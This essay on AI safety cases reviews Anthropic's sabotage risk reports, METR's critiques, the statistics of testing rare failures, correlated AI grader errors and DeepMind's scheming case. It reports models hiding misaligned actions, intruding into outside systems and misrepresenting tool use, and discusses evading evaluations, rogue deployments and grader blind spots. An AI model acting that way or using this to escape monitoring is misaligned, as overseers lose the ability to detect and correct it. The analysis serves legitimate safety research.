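METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low. It had seen an unredacted draft and additional non-public evidence, and had interviewed Anthropic staff. Of the three general claims, METR fully accepted only the one about unreliability and "mostly" agreed with the other two.

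METR still found faults in the supporting argument. Anthropic had counted the model's vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get round its safeguards) as a sign of unreliability. METR thought this was barely any evidence about whether the model could do complex work, since being easy to trick is largely separate from being capable.

METR also doubted that "tens of minutes" was a firm limit, because a very expensive scaffold, such as one that takes a vote among 1,000 attempts, might make Opus 4 reliable on many software tasks that need an hour or more of autonomous work. Voting can make a model reliable even if its single runs are not, as long as its errors vary between runs. If a model picks the right one of two answers 60% of the time, the majority of 101 independent attempts will be right about 98% of the time. But if it is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers that to about 2%.

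METR did not think this changed the conclusion, because such scaffolds are costly and impractical, and a model that can reliably do an hour of software work would probably still fall far short of the abilities needed for dangerous sabotage. If so, the safety of Opus 4 depended on the gap between its abilities and those needed for dangerous sabotage. That gap is much larger than the one between tens of minutes and an hour, and nobody had measured it.

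METR also made a request that has become more important with time, asking Anthropic to say which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence came out differently. METR could not tell how much the claim about unreliability depended on the test results, on informal impressions and on the comparison with earlier models.

METR's review improved the report. An earlier version of the review listed 23 issues, six of them significant. The published version lists 12, three of them significant, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of the earlier issues.

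### Time horizons as safety thresholds

METR quantified a comparable limit when it assessed two OpenAI models in 2025. It compared each model's time horizon with the length of task it thought a dangerous model would need to manage. GPT-5 fell well short, and so did GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours 40 minutes.

A threshold like this is clearer than Anthropic's wording, which doesn't specify whether the minutes are the agent's or a person's. "Tens of minutes of autonomous action" seems to mean the time the agent spends working. METR measures its horizons in the time a person would take, and half an hour of an agent's work could correspond to several hours of a person's. METR suggested that Anthropic define its second claim, about covering tracks, by the length of task the model could not do.

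The threshold is still a judgement. Nobody has observed what length of task an AI system must be able to complete before it can cause a catastrophe, and METR's test tasks are tidier than real sabotage would be.

Rapid progress also shortened the period for which the argument held. METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max looked six months ahead. If horizons double every four months, a horizon of 2 hours 40 minutes grows to about seven and a half hours over six months. About three months after the assessment, Anthropic released Opus 4.6, with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and Mythos Preview then passed the limit of what METR can measure reliably. A threshold set at several days of work may still be sensible, but METR cannot tell with its current tasks whether a model has crossed it.

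### Opus 4.6 and its occasional errors

By February 2026, Anthropic could no longer describe its best model as unreliable on tasks longer than tens of minutes. In its report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes the model as "highly capable, though not fully reliable" at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours, and as reliable at a much smaller set of generally simpler ones.

"Limited reliability on complex tasks" is still a heading. Under it, Anthropic mentions errors calculating dates, failures to use available tools and accidental file deletions. Opus 4 made mistakes "often" on longer jobs, while Opus 4.6 made these mistakes "occasionally".

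The first report cited unreliability as a reason to doubt that the model could carry out a plan with many steps, while the second cites it as a reason to doubt that the model could keep a dangerous goal hidden through many tests and monitored conversations. Anthropic calls the errors "indirect but non-negligible evidence" that the model could not hide such a goal.

A little arithmetic shows why occasional errors could be enough for the second inference. Suppose a model with a hidden goal gave itself away in one monitored conversation in 1,000. Its chance of getting through 10,000 conversations without a slip would be:

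0.999^10,000 = 0.000045

That is about one in 22,000. A model can be reliable enough to do hours of useful work but not reliable enough to keep a secret for that long, so the narrower claim can remain true after the broader one becomes false.

This calculation depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that people notice the slips. If they notice only one in a hundred, the chance of staying hidden rises to about 90%. The second is that errors with dates and files predict errors in secrecy. They may not, if acting on the goal takes no deliberate effort. METR had raised this doubt about Opus 4. It thought the model could in theory be misaligned in a way closer to instinct than to planning, without this becoming obvious in Anthropic's evaluations, but it considered this unlikely and did not think it led to significant risk.

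Anthropic also bases its inference on the model's training. It sees no plausible way for a model at this level to become reliable enough without extensive training aimed at exactly that, and it says no such training took place. This argument will be weaker for later models if training for ordinary work makes them more careful in general.

Reliability is also less prominent in the structure of the second report. It is one of seven kinds of evidence for the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide misaligned goals, itself one of four main claims. In assessing eight risk pathways, Anthropic relies most on the model's lack of a propensity for sabotage, which it rates as a strong protection on three pathways and a moderate one on the other five. It rates monitoring and related safeguards as moderate on five and weak on three. Anthropic says it lists a capability limit separately only where the limit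 would directly stop the model. More often, such limits help indirectly by making simple safeguards more likely to work.

Anthropic also dropped the separate entry for leaks of company secrets from its list of pathways. This was the pathway it had been least able to rule out for Opus 4. Anthropic had already described a leak as the pathway furthest from direct catastrophic harm, which is a reason to give it less attention, but unreliability was also less relevant to this pathway than to any other.

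METR (2026) reviewed this report twice, first in the version of 11 February and then in a revised version that it received on 3 March. In its review of the February version, METR cited its own estimate of the model's time horizon as evidence of how far Anthropic's models had advanced. METR had previously used the same measure as a threshold for OpenAI's models.

### A staff survey in place of test scores

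The Opus 4.6 report also makes a claim about long software projects, and the evidence for that claim changed more than its wording. The model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research ability, so those tests could no longer show that it lacked the ability. Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom expected the model to be able to replace an entry-level researcher soon.

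The same employees estimated how much the model increased their productivity. Their answers ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152%. Some of the spread may come from real differences between jobs, but it is too wide for a survey of this size to establish how useful the model is.

Sixteen matching answers are also weaker evidence than they look. If Anthropic had picked the 16 at random, the result would be compatible with up to 17% of all staff holding the opposite view, by the same formula that applies to repeated test failures. A larger survey would narrow that range, but it would still measure only employees' beliefs about the model.

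The reported limits are mainly missing or weak capabilities, rather than lapses of consistency. Staff thought the model could not manage an ambiguous week-long task by itself or weigh the organisation's priorities when making trade-offs. They also said it lacked taste in finding simple solutions and struggled to change course when it learned something new. These weaknesses may disappear at a different time from arithmetic slips.

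Anthropic acknowledged that the argument was "more tenuous than for any previous model", partly because of the kernel-optimisation result, and said that near-future models would probably cross the threshold.

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, it said it had committed to writing sabotage reports for its stronger models so that compliance with its policy would not depend on difficult and subjective assessments of what they could do. But the report that followed reproduces one of those assessments to support its fourth claim.

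Later in February, Anthropic also published its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers several kinds of risk and keeps the four-claim structure and the heading about limited reliability. METR objected to the section on automated AI research. In an updated review that took account of changes Anthropic was planning, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought that a survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. METR's own research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

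That verdict is about automated research, not sabotage, and METR was judging the argument more than the level of risk. But Anthropic used staff opinion for a similar purpose in its sabotage report, and METR's objections about sample size and calibration apply there too.

### Mythos Preview and the limits that remained

In April 2026 Anthropic largely stopped citing general limits on capability as a reason to think its newest model was safe. It still cited limits related to covert activity and reliability. The first version of Anthropic's update discusses these under the headings "Opaque reasoning", "Secret keeping" and "Careful and decisive action". The last is the closest to the earlier claim that Opus 4 was unreliable.

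The change fits Anthropic's belief that the model might manage every task in its sabotage scenarios if it could keep retrying. The company could still argue that the model would reveal what it was doing, but new evidence weakened that argument too. Anthropic had seen the model take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks and, in rare cases, had seen earlier versions actively obscure what they had done. The company considered this undesirable but did not think it implied a significantly higher risk of serious harm.

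It still rated the overall risk "very low", but higher than for previous models. The increase is the first sign in the series that losing a capability limit, along with the wider access people give to more capable models, had affected the conclusion. Anthropic had said in the first report that it could not reach a consensus on a precise probability, so readers cannot tell how much higher the risk was or how close it had come to the next label.

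Anthropic also relies on safeguards against misuse for hacking. In its June system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, it reports that these safeguards are extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break. Unlike a claim that the model cannot hack, this claim can remain true as the model gets better at hacking, as long as the safeguards keep up.

### Starting a rogue deployment and sustaining one

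METR concluded in its Frontier Risk Report that the AI agents of February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not to make it highly robust. A rogue deployment is a group of agents that runs inside an AI company without its permission.

This is still a claim of inability, but it concedes the first step. Starting a rogue deployment takes one success, while sustaining it takes an unbroken run of them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a deployment has a fixed chance of surviving each day, independent of the day before:

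| Chance of surviving one day | Chance of surviving 30 days |
|---|---|
| 95% | 21% |
| 99% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 97% |

An improvement of only four percentage points, from the first row to the second, changes the likely outcome from discovery within a month to survival. A limit on robustness may therefore not last long unless the company improves its defences at the same time. METR's conclusion also does not cover Mythos 5, GPT-6 or any later model, or indirect ways in which AI systems might undermine human control.

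Anthropic's and METR's positions in the spring of 2026 were fairly compatible. Both thought that agents would have trouble misbehaving seriously for long without someone noticing, though neither argued that agents were too clumsy to misbehave seriously at all.

### The August report and strong covert capabilities

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's models as of mid-July. It makes eight claims, none of which concerns general unreliability. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which roughly means the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. The old idea that a complicated plan can go wrong in many places now appears only in a supporting argument further down.

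Many of the other claims depend on the first, and Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic accepts that several later claims would fail if the first were false. Anthropic has looked for severe hidden misalignment and treats its failure to find any as evidence that there probably is none. That inference is sound only if a misaligned model would have left detectable signs. Anthropic's list of limitations begins with the possibility that its models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

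Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic's argument still supported a rating of "very low", but the company chose the higher rating because it had become less certain that the argument was right. Mowshowitz supports this decision and would have rated the risk "low" even if he had accepted nearly all of the claims.

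He thinks the claim about covert capabilities is probably true for now, but has little confidence in the evidence for it. Most of that evidence comes from evaluations, and a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise an evaluation and behave differently. He also points out that Anthropic was late to discover its own models' intrusions into outside systems. The models made no attempt to hide these intrusions, so Anthropic should be careful about what it infers from not having seen anything worse.

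His objection is strong against the assumption that Anthropic would notice a problem quickly. It is weaker against the claim about the models' abilities, because those incidents showed a lapse in the company's attention and did not test how well a model can hide. In practice, however, a model needs less skill to go unnoticed when people are watching it less closely.

Outside scrutiny of this part of the report was also lighter than before. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic could veto publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A year earlier, METR obtained written answers, internal materials and interviews before accepting the simpler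 claim that Opus 4 was unreliable.

METR had much better access for the section on automated research. It agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had said in the report that it was less confident than before because its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities" (quoted in Axios).

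### Whether a narrower claim is a better one

Over ten months, Anthropic's claim about its models has narrowed from complex work in general to the ability to act in secret. The evidence has also shifted from test results and visible mistakes towards the judgement of people who know the models well.

The second change is one of degree. The reports no longer include a test that the models clearly fail and that a dangerous model would have to pass. But Anthropic's first report already relied partly on judgement, in the form of informal testing and an intuitive bound, and the August report still includes numbers. Mowshowitz cites one measure from that report of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, on which Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%.

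A defender of Anthropic can reply that its safety case changed with the evidence, as a safety case should, and that it would have been false to call Opus 4.6 unreliable beyond tens of minutes. Anthropic excluded newer models from its first report when they did not fit the argument. In its second, it warned that the case for a capability limit was weaker than ever and would probably fail soon, and in August it raised the rating. Clymer and colleagues had expected such a move away from inability arguments as systems improved.

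This reply is right about each individual revision, because the new claim was more accurate than the old one would have been. Engineers in other industries also revise their safety cases when a system changes. A company that kept the same wording while its models improved would deserve much more criticism.

It is less convincing about the series as a whole, because Anthropic did not say in advance what would change its conclusion. In October 2025 Anthropic listed limited capability as one support for that conclusion and said the risk could rise substantially if this support weakened. Over the next six months it weakened substantially, but the rating stayed at "very low". Better monitoring and better evidence about the models' goals may have made up for the loss, or unreliability may never have mattered as much as the first report implied. A reader cannot tell which is true, because Anthropic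 never specified how much of the conclusion rested on each support. METR had asked for this information in its first review.

When the rating did change, the stated reason was a series of real incidents, which shows that the conclusion can respond to evidence. But the warning came from something going wrong. Measuring capability was supposed to provide an earlier signal by showing when a capability limit no longer held.

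Mowshowitz makes a related complaint about Anthropic's risk thresholds, some of which the company reworded for the August report. He expects that if a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, Anthropic would change the threshold or find another way to disregard the crossing. He also expects the company to act if a model were plainly dangerous but hadn't crossed a threshold. He thinks Anthropic has mostly made good release decisions, but he objects that a commitment loses its purpose if the company can revise it just when it would apply. He wants the bar for such changes to be much higher.

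The narrower claim is also harder to prove wrong. Anyone who gave Opus 4 a long job could see whether it failed, and a few clear successes would have refuted the claim that it was unreliable. But a model that acted covertly and succeeded would leave its developer with the same records as a model that had done nothing. Failed covert attempts can therefore support Anthropic's current claim, but the company is least likely to see the successes that would refute it.

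## Why inconsistent systems are harder to make a safety argument about

In a trustworthiness argument, a developer contends that a capable model will consistently behave as intended. The main evidence is records with no sign of misbehaviour. This evidence is stronger when there are more records and when the tested tasks closely resemble real ones. Inconsistency makes it harder to gather enough records and to make the tests realistic enough.

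### What a clean test record proves

The 3/n rule for a model that keeps failing to break into a network also applies to harmful acts by a model, where n is the number of independent trials without such an act.

| Claimed limit on the failure rate | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | About 46,000 |
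| 1 in a million | About 3 million | About 4.6 million |

If the model fails once, the number of trials required in the last row rises from 3 million to about 4.7 million. A model that only just meets the target, with a true failure rate of one in a million, has only a 5% chance of passing the test by getting through 3 million trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, a model needs a true failure rate of about one in 28 million.

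A conventional program that gives the same output for the same input is easier to test than a model that chooses its words at random. If the program has 10,000 possible inputs, 10,000 runs cover every case. The model might misbehave on one of those inputs 1% of the time, and a single run would probably miss it. Ruling out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence takes 299 clean runs of each input, or about 3 million in all. Developers can often switch off the random choice of words, but a slightly different wording of the input can still produce a different answer, and nobody can list all the wordings.

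### Limits that software engineers found in the 1990s

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. A common requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked whether anyone could show that complex software meets such a target.

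They considered an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure. The chance that it will run for another t hours without one is then:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of no failure in the next 1,000 hours, and a 95% chance of no failure in the next 53 hours or so. To have an even chance of a billion hours without a failure, the system must first be tested for a billion hours without one.

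In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to measure very low failure rates by testing. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, the expected wait for a first failure is over a million years when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but also notes that it can rarely demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

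Finding and fixing faults does not avoid the problem. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the average time between failures at that point. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the average. The faults that caused the most frequent failures were found first, so later faults took longer to find and fixing them improved the program less. A fix can also introduce a new and possibly worse fault, so the developer has to run the changed program for a long time again to be confident that it has not.

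An assessor who has other grounds for trusting a system can start from that belief, but may choose a conveniently optimistic one. Conservative Bayesian inference, a later family of methods, reduces this risk by asking the assessor for only a partial belief and assuming the worst about everything else. Suppose that before any testing an assessor is 90% sure that the failure rate is at most one in 10 million, and wants to be 95% sure that it is no more than one in a million. The worst case is that the rate is exactly one in 10 million if the assessor is right, and just over one in a million if not. After n clean trials, the odds that the rate is low enough are:

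(0.9 / 0.1) × e^(0.0000009 × n)

The odds reach 19 to 1, a probability of 95%, after about 830,000 trials instead of 3 million. An assessor who starts at 50% needs about 3.3 million trials, so a belief that weak does not reduce the testing needed.

The 90% is hard to justify for a newly trained model. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer with no other information should give it a (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of succeeding again. Eight successes would support 90%, but the developer would need to know that all eight earlier models met the target and that the new one is similar enough to belong in the series.

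### Many runs of the same prompt

Developers can test language models more quickly than flight software. Butler and Finelli noted that if a system handles one input a month and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, only 16 days of testing would be needed to show that it meets the aircraft target. A developer can likewise run thousands of copies of a model at once, so 3 million trials are feasible. However, the deployed model may handle a billion requests a day, so a failure rate of one in a million would mean 1,000 failures a day.

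The 3/n rule also requires independent trials, and repeated runs of one prompt are not independent. A prompt that misleads the model once is likely to mislead it again. If a developer runs each prompt m times, N runs in total are worth roughly this many independent trials:

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between runs of the same prompt. It is 0 if the prompt makes no difference to the chance of failure, and 1 if every run of a prompt gives the same result. With a correlation of 0.5, the same number of runs can be worth very different amounts:

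| Test | Total runs | Effective trials | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 prompts, once each | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 prompts, ten times each | 10,000 | About 1,800 | 0.16% |
| 100 prompts, 100 times each | 10,000 | About 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 prompts, 1,000 times each | 1,000,000 | About 2,000 | 0.15% |

The last test takes 100 times as much work as the second and proves almost nothing more. A partly consistent system is therefore hard to test, because one run is not enough to show that it handles a prompt safely, and many runs of that prompt provide little evidence about how it handles others.

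These figures are rough, because the formula is meant for estimating averages, not for counting trials without failures. The correlation is also hard to measure. If no run has failed, the developer has to use a value measured on a more common kind of error. Results may also be correlated across prompts that differ in wording but come from the same template, so even the first row of the table can overstate the evidence.

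### Tests that differ from real use

A clean record applies only to the conditions of the test. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that the same operating system could be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that engineers had no way to convert a result from one environment to another. Language models can also often tell a test from real use, and may behave differently in the two.

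In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI measured this difference and tried to reduce it. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed the last answer and had the new model write one instead. An AI grader then checked the new answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Another model, asked whether each conversation was a test, identified at least 98.9% of conventional tests but labelled only about 5% of the simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones.

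The forecasts correctly predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases with a large change, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, they were no more accurate on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

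Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated software and the real product, not from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. That is encouraging for common misbehaviour, since engineers can probably make the simulation more faithful, but it doesn't help with very rare failures. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million; the chance is about 10%. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents the method as a supplement to targeted tests and red-teaming.

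Evidence about one version of a model is also weaker evidence about the next. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, so testing GPT-5 would not have measured it. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour often varied more from week to week while a single model was in use than between one model and the next, perhaps partly because OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions. A safety case that quotes a single failure rate may therefore be out of date before the next model is released.

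### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

A developer might be able to predict failures that are too rare to observe from near misses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this by measuring the probability that a prompt produces a harmful answer, rather than recording only whether it did. A prompt that the model nearly always refuses may still have a one-in-10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, and some prompts have a much higher chance than others.

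They found that the highest of these probabilities rises in a regular way as the number of prompts grows. In an invented example, the most dangerous of 100 prompts has a probability of 10^−8 of producing the harmful answer, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a probability of 10^−4. The exponent halves when the number of prompts grows tenfold. If the pattern continues, the highest probability will be 10^−2 for 10,000 prompts and 10^−1, or 10%, for 100,000. A developer who has tested only 1,000 prompts, none of which came close to working, can therefore forecast that 100,000 prompts from users will include one that works 10% of the time.

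Jones and colleagues fitted a line to the ten highest scores in the test. They tried the method on requests for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Anthropic models from 2024. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all their settings. Underestimating the risk is the more dangerous kind of mistake, and the method did so 34% of the time, while a simpler statistical model did so 72% of the time.

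A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten is good enough to warn a developer that a problem is coming, but that margin is wide for a safety case with a numerical limit. The researchers also never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond their tests, because checking a forecast for billions of prompts would have cost too much. They drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, so they did not examine what happens when users behave differently from testers.

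The method did worse in a later test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied it to real user messages that a filter had marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

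Their explanation is that real use contains rare kinds of input that a small test set lacks. In one experiment, the model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were attacks that a computer had optimised against it. A test set of 44 prompts had an 87% chance of containing no such attack, while a set of 891 had a 94% chance of containing at least one. Without any attacks in the test set, the fitted line could forecast only how the model would respond to ordinary prompts. Jones and colleagues generated all their prompts for a given substance in the same way, which may be why their forecasts held up better.

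No statistical refinement can fully solve this. If a model's behaviour on common inputs reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones, a forecaster who sees only common inputs cannot predict the rare failures. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore suggest changing the model. They trained small models to make the forecast more accurate, and in the password experiment the squared error fell by a factor of about 60. The method has worked on models of up to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. They warn that a model trained to lower its risk score might learn to misbehave in a way the score does not measure. Their score covered only the first word of the reply, so they checked whether the trained models leaked the password later in the reply and found no leaks.

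In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) instead search for rare failures directly. They start with random prompts, keep those with the worst results, search nearby for worse ones and repeat. If one prompt in ten passes the threshold at each of six stages, the final behaviour has a probability of 0.1^6, or one in a million, but the search takes far fewer than a million runs. They estimated how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long answers with as few as 200 runs. But they generated the prompts artificially from another model's vocabulary, and they warn that the results don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

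*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a different shortcut. The researchers make an unsafe version of the model, which produces harmful answers more often, and use the known differences between the two versions to calculate how often the original would produce them.

Such shortcuts can fail without warning. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared methods for estimating how often small models produce outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Some methods never found a prompt that triggered the rarest outputs, and so estimated their probability as zero. Another tended to overestimate, which Parulekar and Liu consider preferable when the failure would be a catastrophe. A safety case that relies on one of these estimates should therefore include a test of the method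 on cases where the true rate is known.

### Whether checkers can cancel each other's errors

Random errors have one attraction for a developer, because they can cancel out. Suppose that three AI checkers each judge an answer wrongly 10% of the time, and that the developer goes with the majority. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

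Combining three mediocre checkers would make a fairly good one, with an error rate of 2.8%, and combining more would make an excellent one. Engineers use the same reasoning to build reliable hardware from unreliable parts.

Butler and Finelli examined what happens when engineers assume that separately written programs fail independently. Suppose that three such programs each fail on one input in a million, and that a system runs all three once a second and takes the majority result. If the failures are independent, the chance that the system fails within an hour is about one in 100 million. Without that assumption, the chance could be anything from zero to about one in 100. Nearly all the apparent safety therefore comes from assuming independence.

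The evidence was against the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions of one program each processed a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than they would have by chance. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others. If one version fails on an input, that input is probably hard, so the other versions are more likely to fail on it too.

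Suppose a tenth of the answers are hard to judge, and each of the three AI checkers misjudges 64% of the hard ones and 4% of the rest. Each checker's overall error rate is still 10%.

| | One checker | Majority of 3 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers equally hard | 10% | 2.8% | Almost 0% |
| A tenth of the answers are hard | 10% | 7.5% | 10% |

Three checkers help only a little with hard cases. Adding 98 more removes that benefit, because a large majority will then be wrong about almost every hard answer. The developer might also take the checkers' agreement as a sign that they were right.

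AI models do share errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models in one comparison got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000. If each model had been wrong on half the questions independently of the others, the expected number would have been far below one. On some of the 160, all the models chose the same wrong answer from ten options. (A few of these may be mistakes in the answer key, since 37 models can also agree because they are right.)

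Using models from different companies does not guarantee that their errors will be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. This pair is extreme, but it shows that developers have to measure how much models' errors overlap rather than infer it from which companies made them.

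The formula for repeated prompts also gives a rough estimate of how many independent checkers a panel is equivalent to. If the errors of nine checkers have a correlation of 0.44, the panel is equivalent to about two independent checkers. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a study of AI judges with the same ratio in its title, "Nine judges, two effective votes".

### Safety evidence that depends on AI graders

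Shared errors matter for safety cases because developers use AI models to grade the millions of test results that people cannot read themselves. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 to grade the answers of later GPT-5 models, and they state that their results depend on these graders. OpenAI had validated the graders, but a grader from the same family may well share some blind spots with the model it grades.

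Checking the forecast against later real use does not remove this problem, because the same graders produced both the forecast and the later measurement. If they could not recognise some kind of deception, it would be missing from both figures, and the forecast would still look accurate. An independent check would need a different source of evidence, such as complaints from users, logs of what the software did, or people reading a random sample.

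Ordinary grading errors also limit how rare a failure a developer can measure:

- **Missed failures.** If the grader catches 80% of harmful answers at random, a claim of one in a million needs 3.75 million clean trials instead of 3 million. If it never catches a certain kind, no number of trials will support a claim about that kind.
- **False alarms.** If the grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, it will flag about 3,000 of them in 3 million trials. Someone has to examine all of these to find out whether any is a real failure.

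False alarms only add expense, since a developer can pay people or use a slower, better grader to check them. Missed failures are more serious because they look the same as good behaviour.

### Which errors obstruct a safety argument

Frequent errors are the easiest to deal with in a safety case. A few thousand varied trials are enough to measure a failure rate of 5% to within about one percentage point. The developer can then show that the errors are harmless, or that an automated check catches them.

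A model that makes the same mistake every time is also manageable once the developer knows about it. One run reveals the mistake, and a rule can keep the model away from that kind of task. The difficulty lies with serious errors that are rare, and it depends on what makes them rare:

| Why the serious error is rare | Whether more testing helps | Whether more AI checkers help |
|---|---|---|
| It happens at random on ordinary tasks | Yes, though a very low limit takes millions of trials | Yes, if they recognise the error when they see it |
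| It happens only on an unusual kind of input | Only if the tests include that kind | Only if that kind of input does not mislead them too |
| It happens often, but graders rarely recognise it | No, unless the grading improves | No, if they share the blind spot |

Inconsistency between runs belongs mainly to the first row. It makes testing more work, but the tests are still useful. The other two rows are more serious obstacles, and a model can have those problems while appearing perfectly consistent in its tests. A developer who reduced only the variation between runs would make the model more pleasant to use and easier to test, but would not help with the hardest part of the safety argument.

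Littlewood and Strigini advised avoiding the need for an extremely low failure rate. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry at the time did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good its test results. Plants therefore also needed separate safety mechanisms.

The same approach suits some uses of AI. Suppose a shop's agent handles 1,000 refunds a day and gets one in 1,000 wrong, and the payment system rejects any refund above $200. The expected loss is then at most $200 a day. The shop needs only a rough estimate of the agent's error rate, and the agent's mistakes don't affect the limit, which is a simple rule in a different system. Such a limit is much harder to find when the answer itself is dangerous, as with instructions for making a weapon. A single answer may be enough to cause the harm, and the filter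 meant to stop it is often another language model, which may fail on the same inputs.

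## How to state a capability limitation in a safety case

Where no simple rule can limit the damage, a developer may argue instead that the model lacks an ability it would need to cause the harm. In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind made this argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro, claiming that it could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing aims its developer did not intend).

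### The scheming case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

The argument has two parts:

- **Severe harm requires two abilities.** A misaligned model would need stealth at the level of the most skilled people. It would also need basic situational awareness, the ability to work out relevant facts about its own deployment and use them.
- **Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them.** The evidence is its poor results on proxy tasks.

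Phuong and colleagues considered three ways a scheming model might do severe harm from inside the company: sabotaging code, sabotaging research and steering people's decisions. They based the stealth requirement on a comparison with employees. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so they reasoned that an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill. The case is therefore partly a control argument, because the model needs great stealth only if people watch it closely.

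The proxy tasks are five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes one of each. In "Strategic Rule Breaking", the model works in customer support and can resolve more tickets by breaking the rules, but a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them. In "Max Tokens", a setting keeps the model's answers too short for its task, and the model has to notice this and change the setting.

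### What outside reviewers found

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines the safety case's argument claim by claim. The six reviewers spent about four person-months on it, with little help from Google DeepMind. They tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the bias of people who assess their own work.

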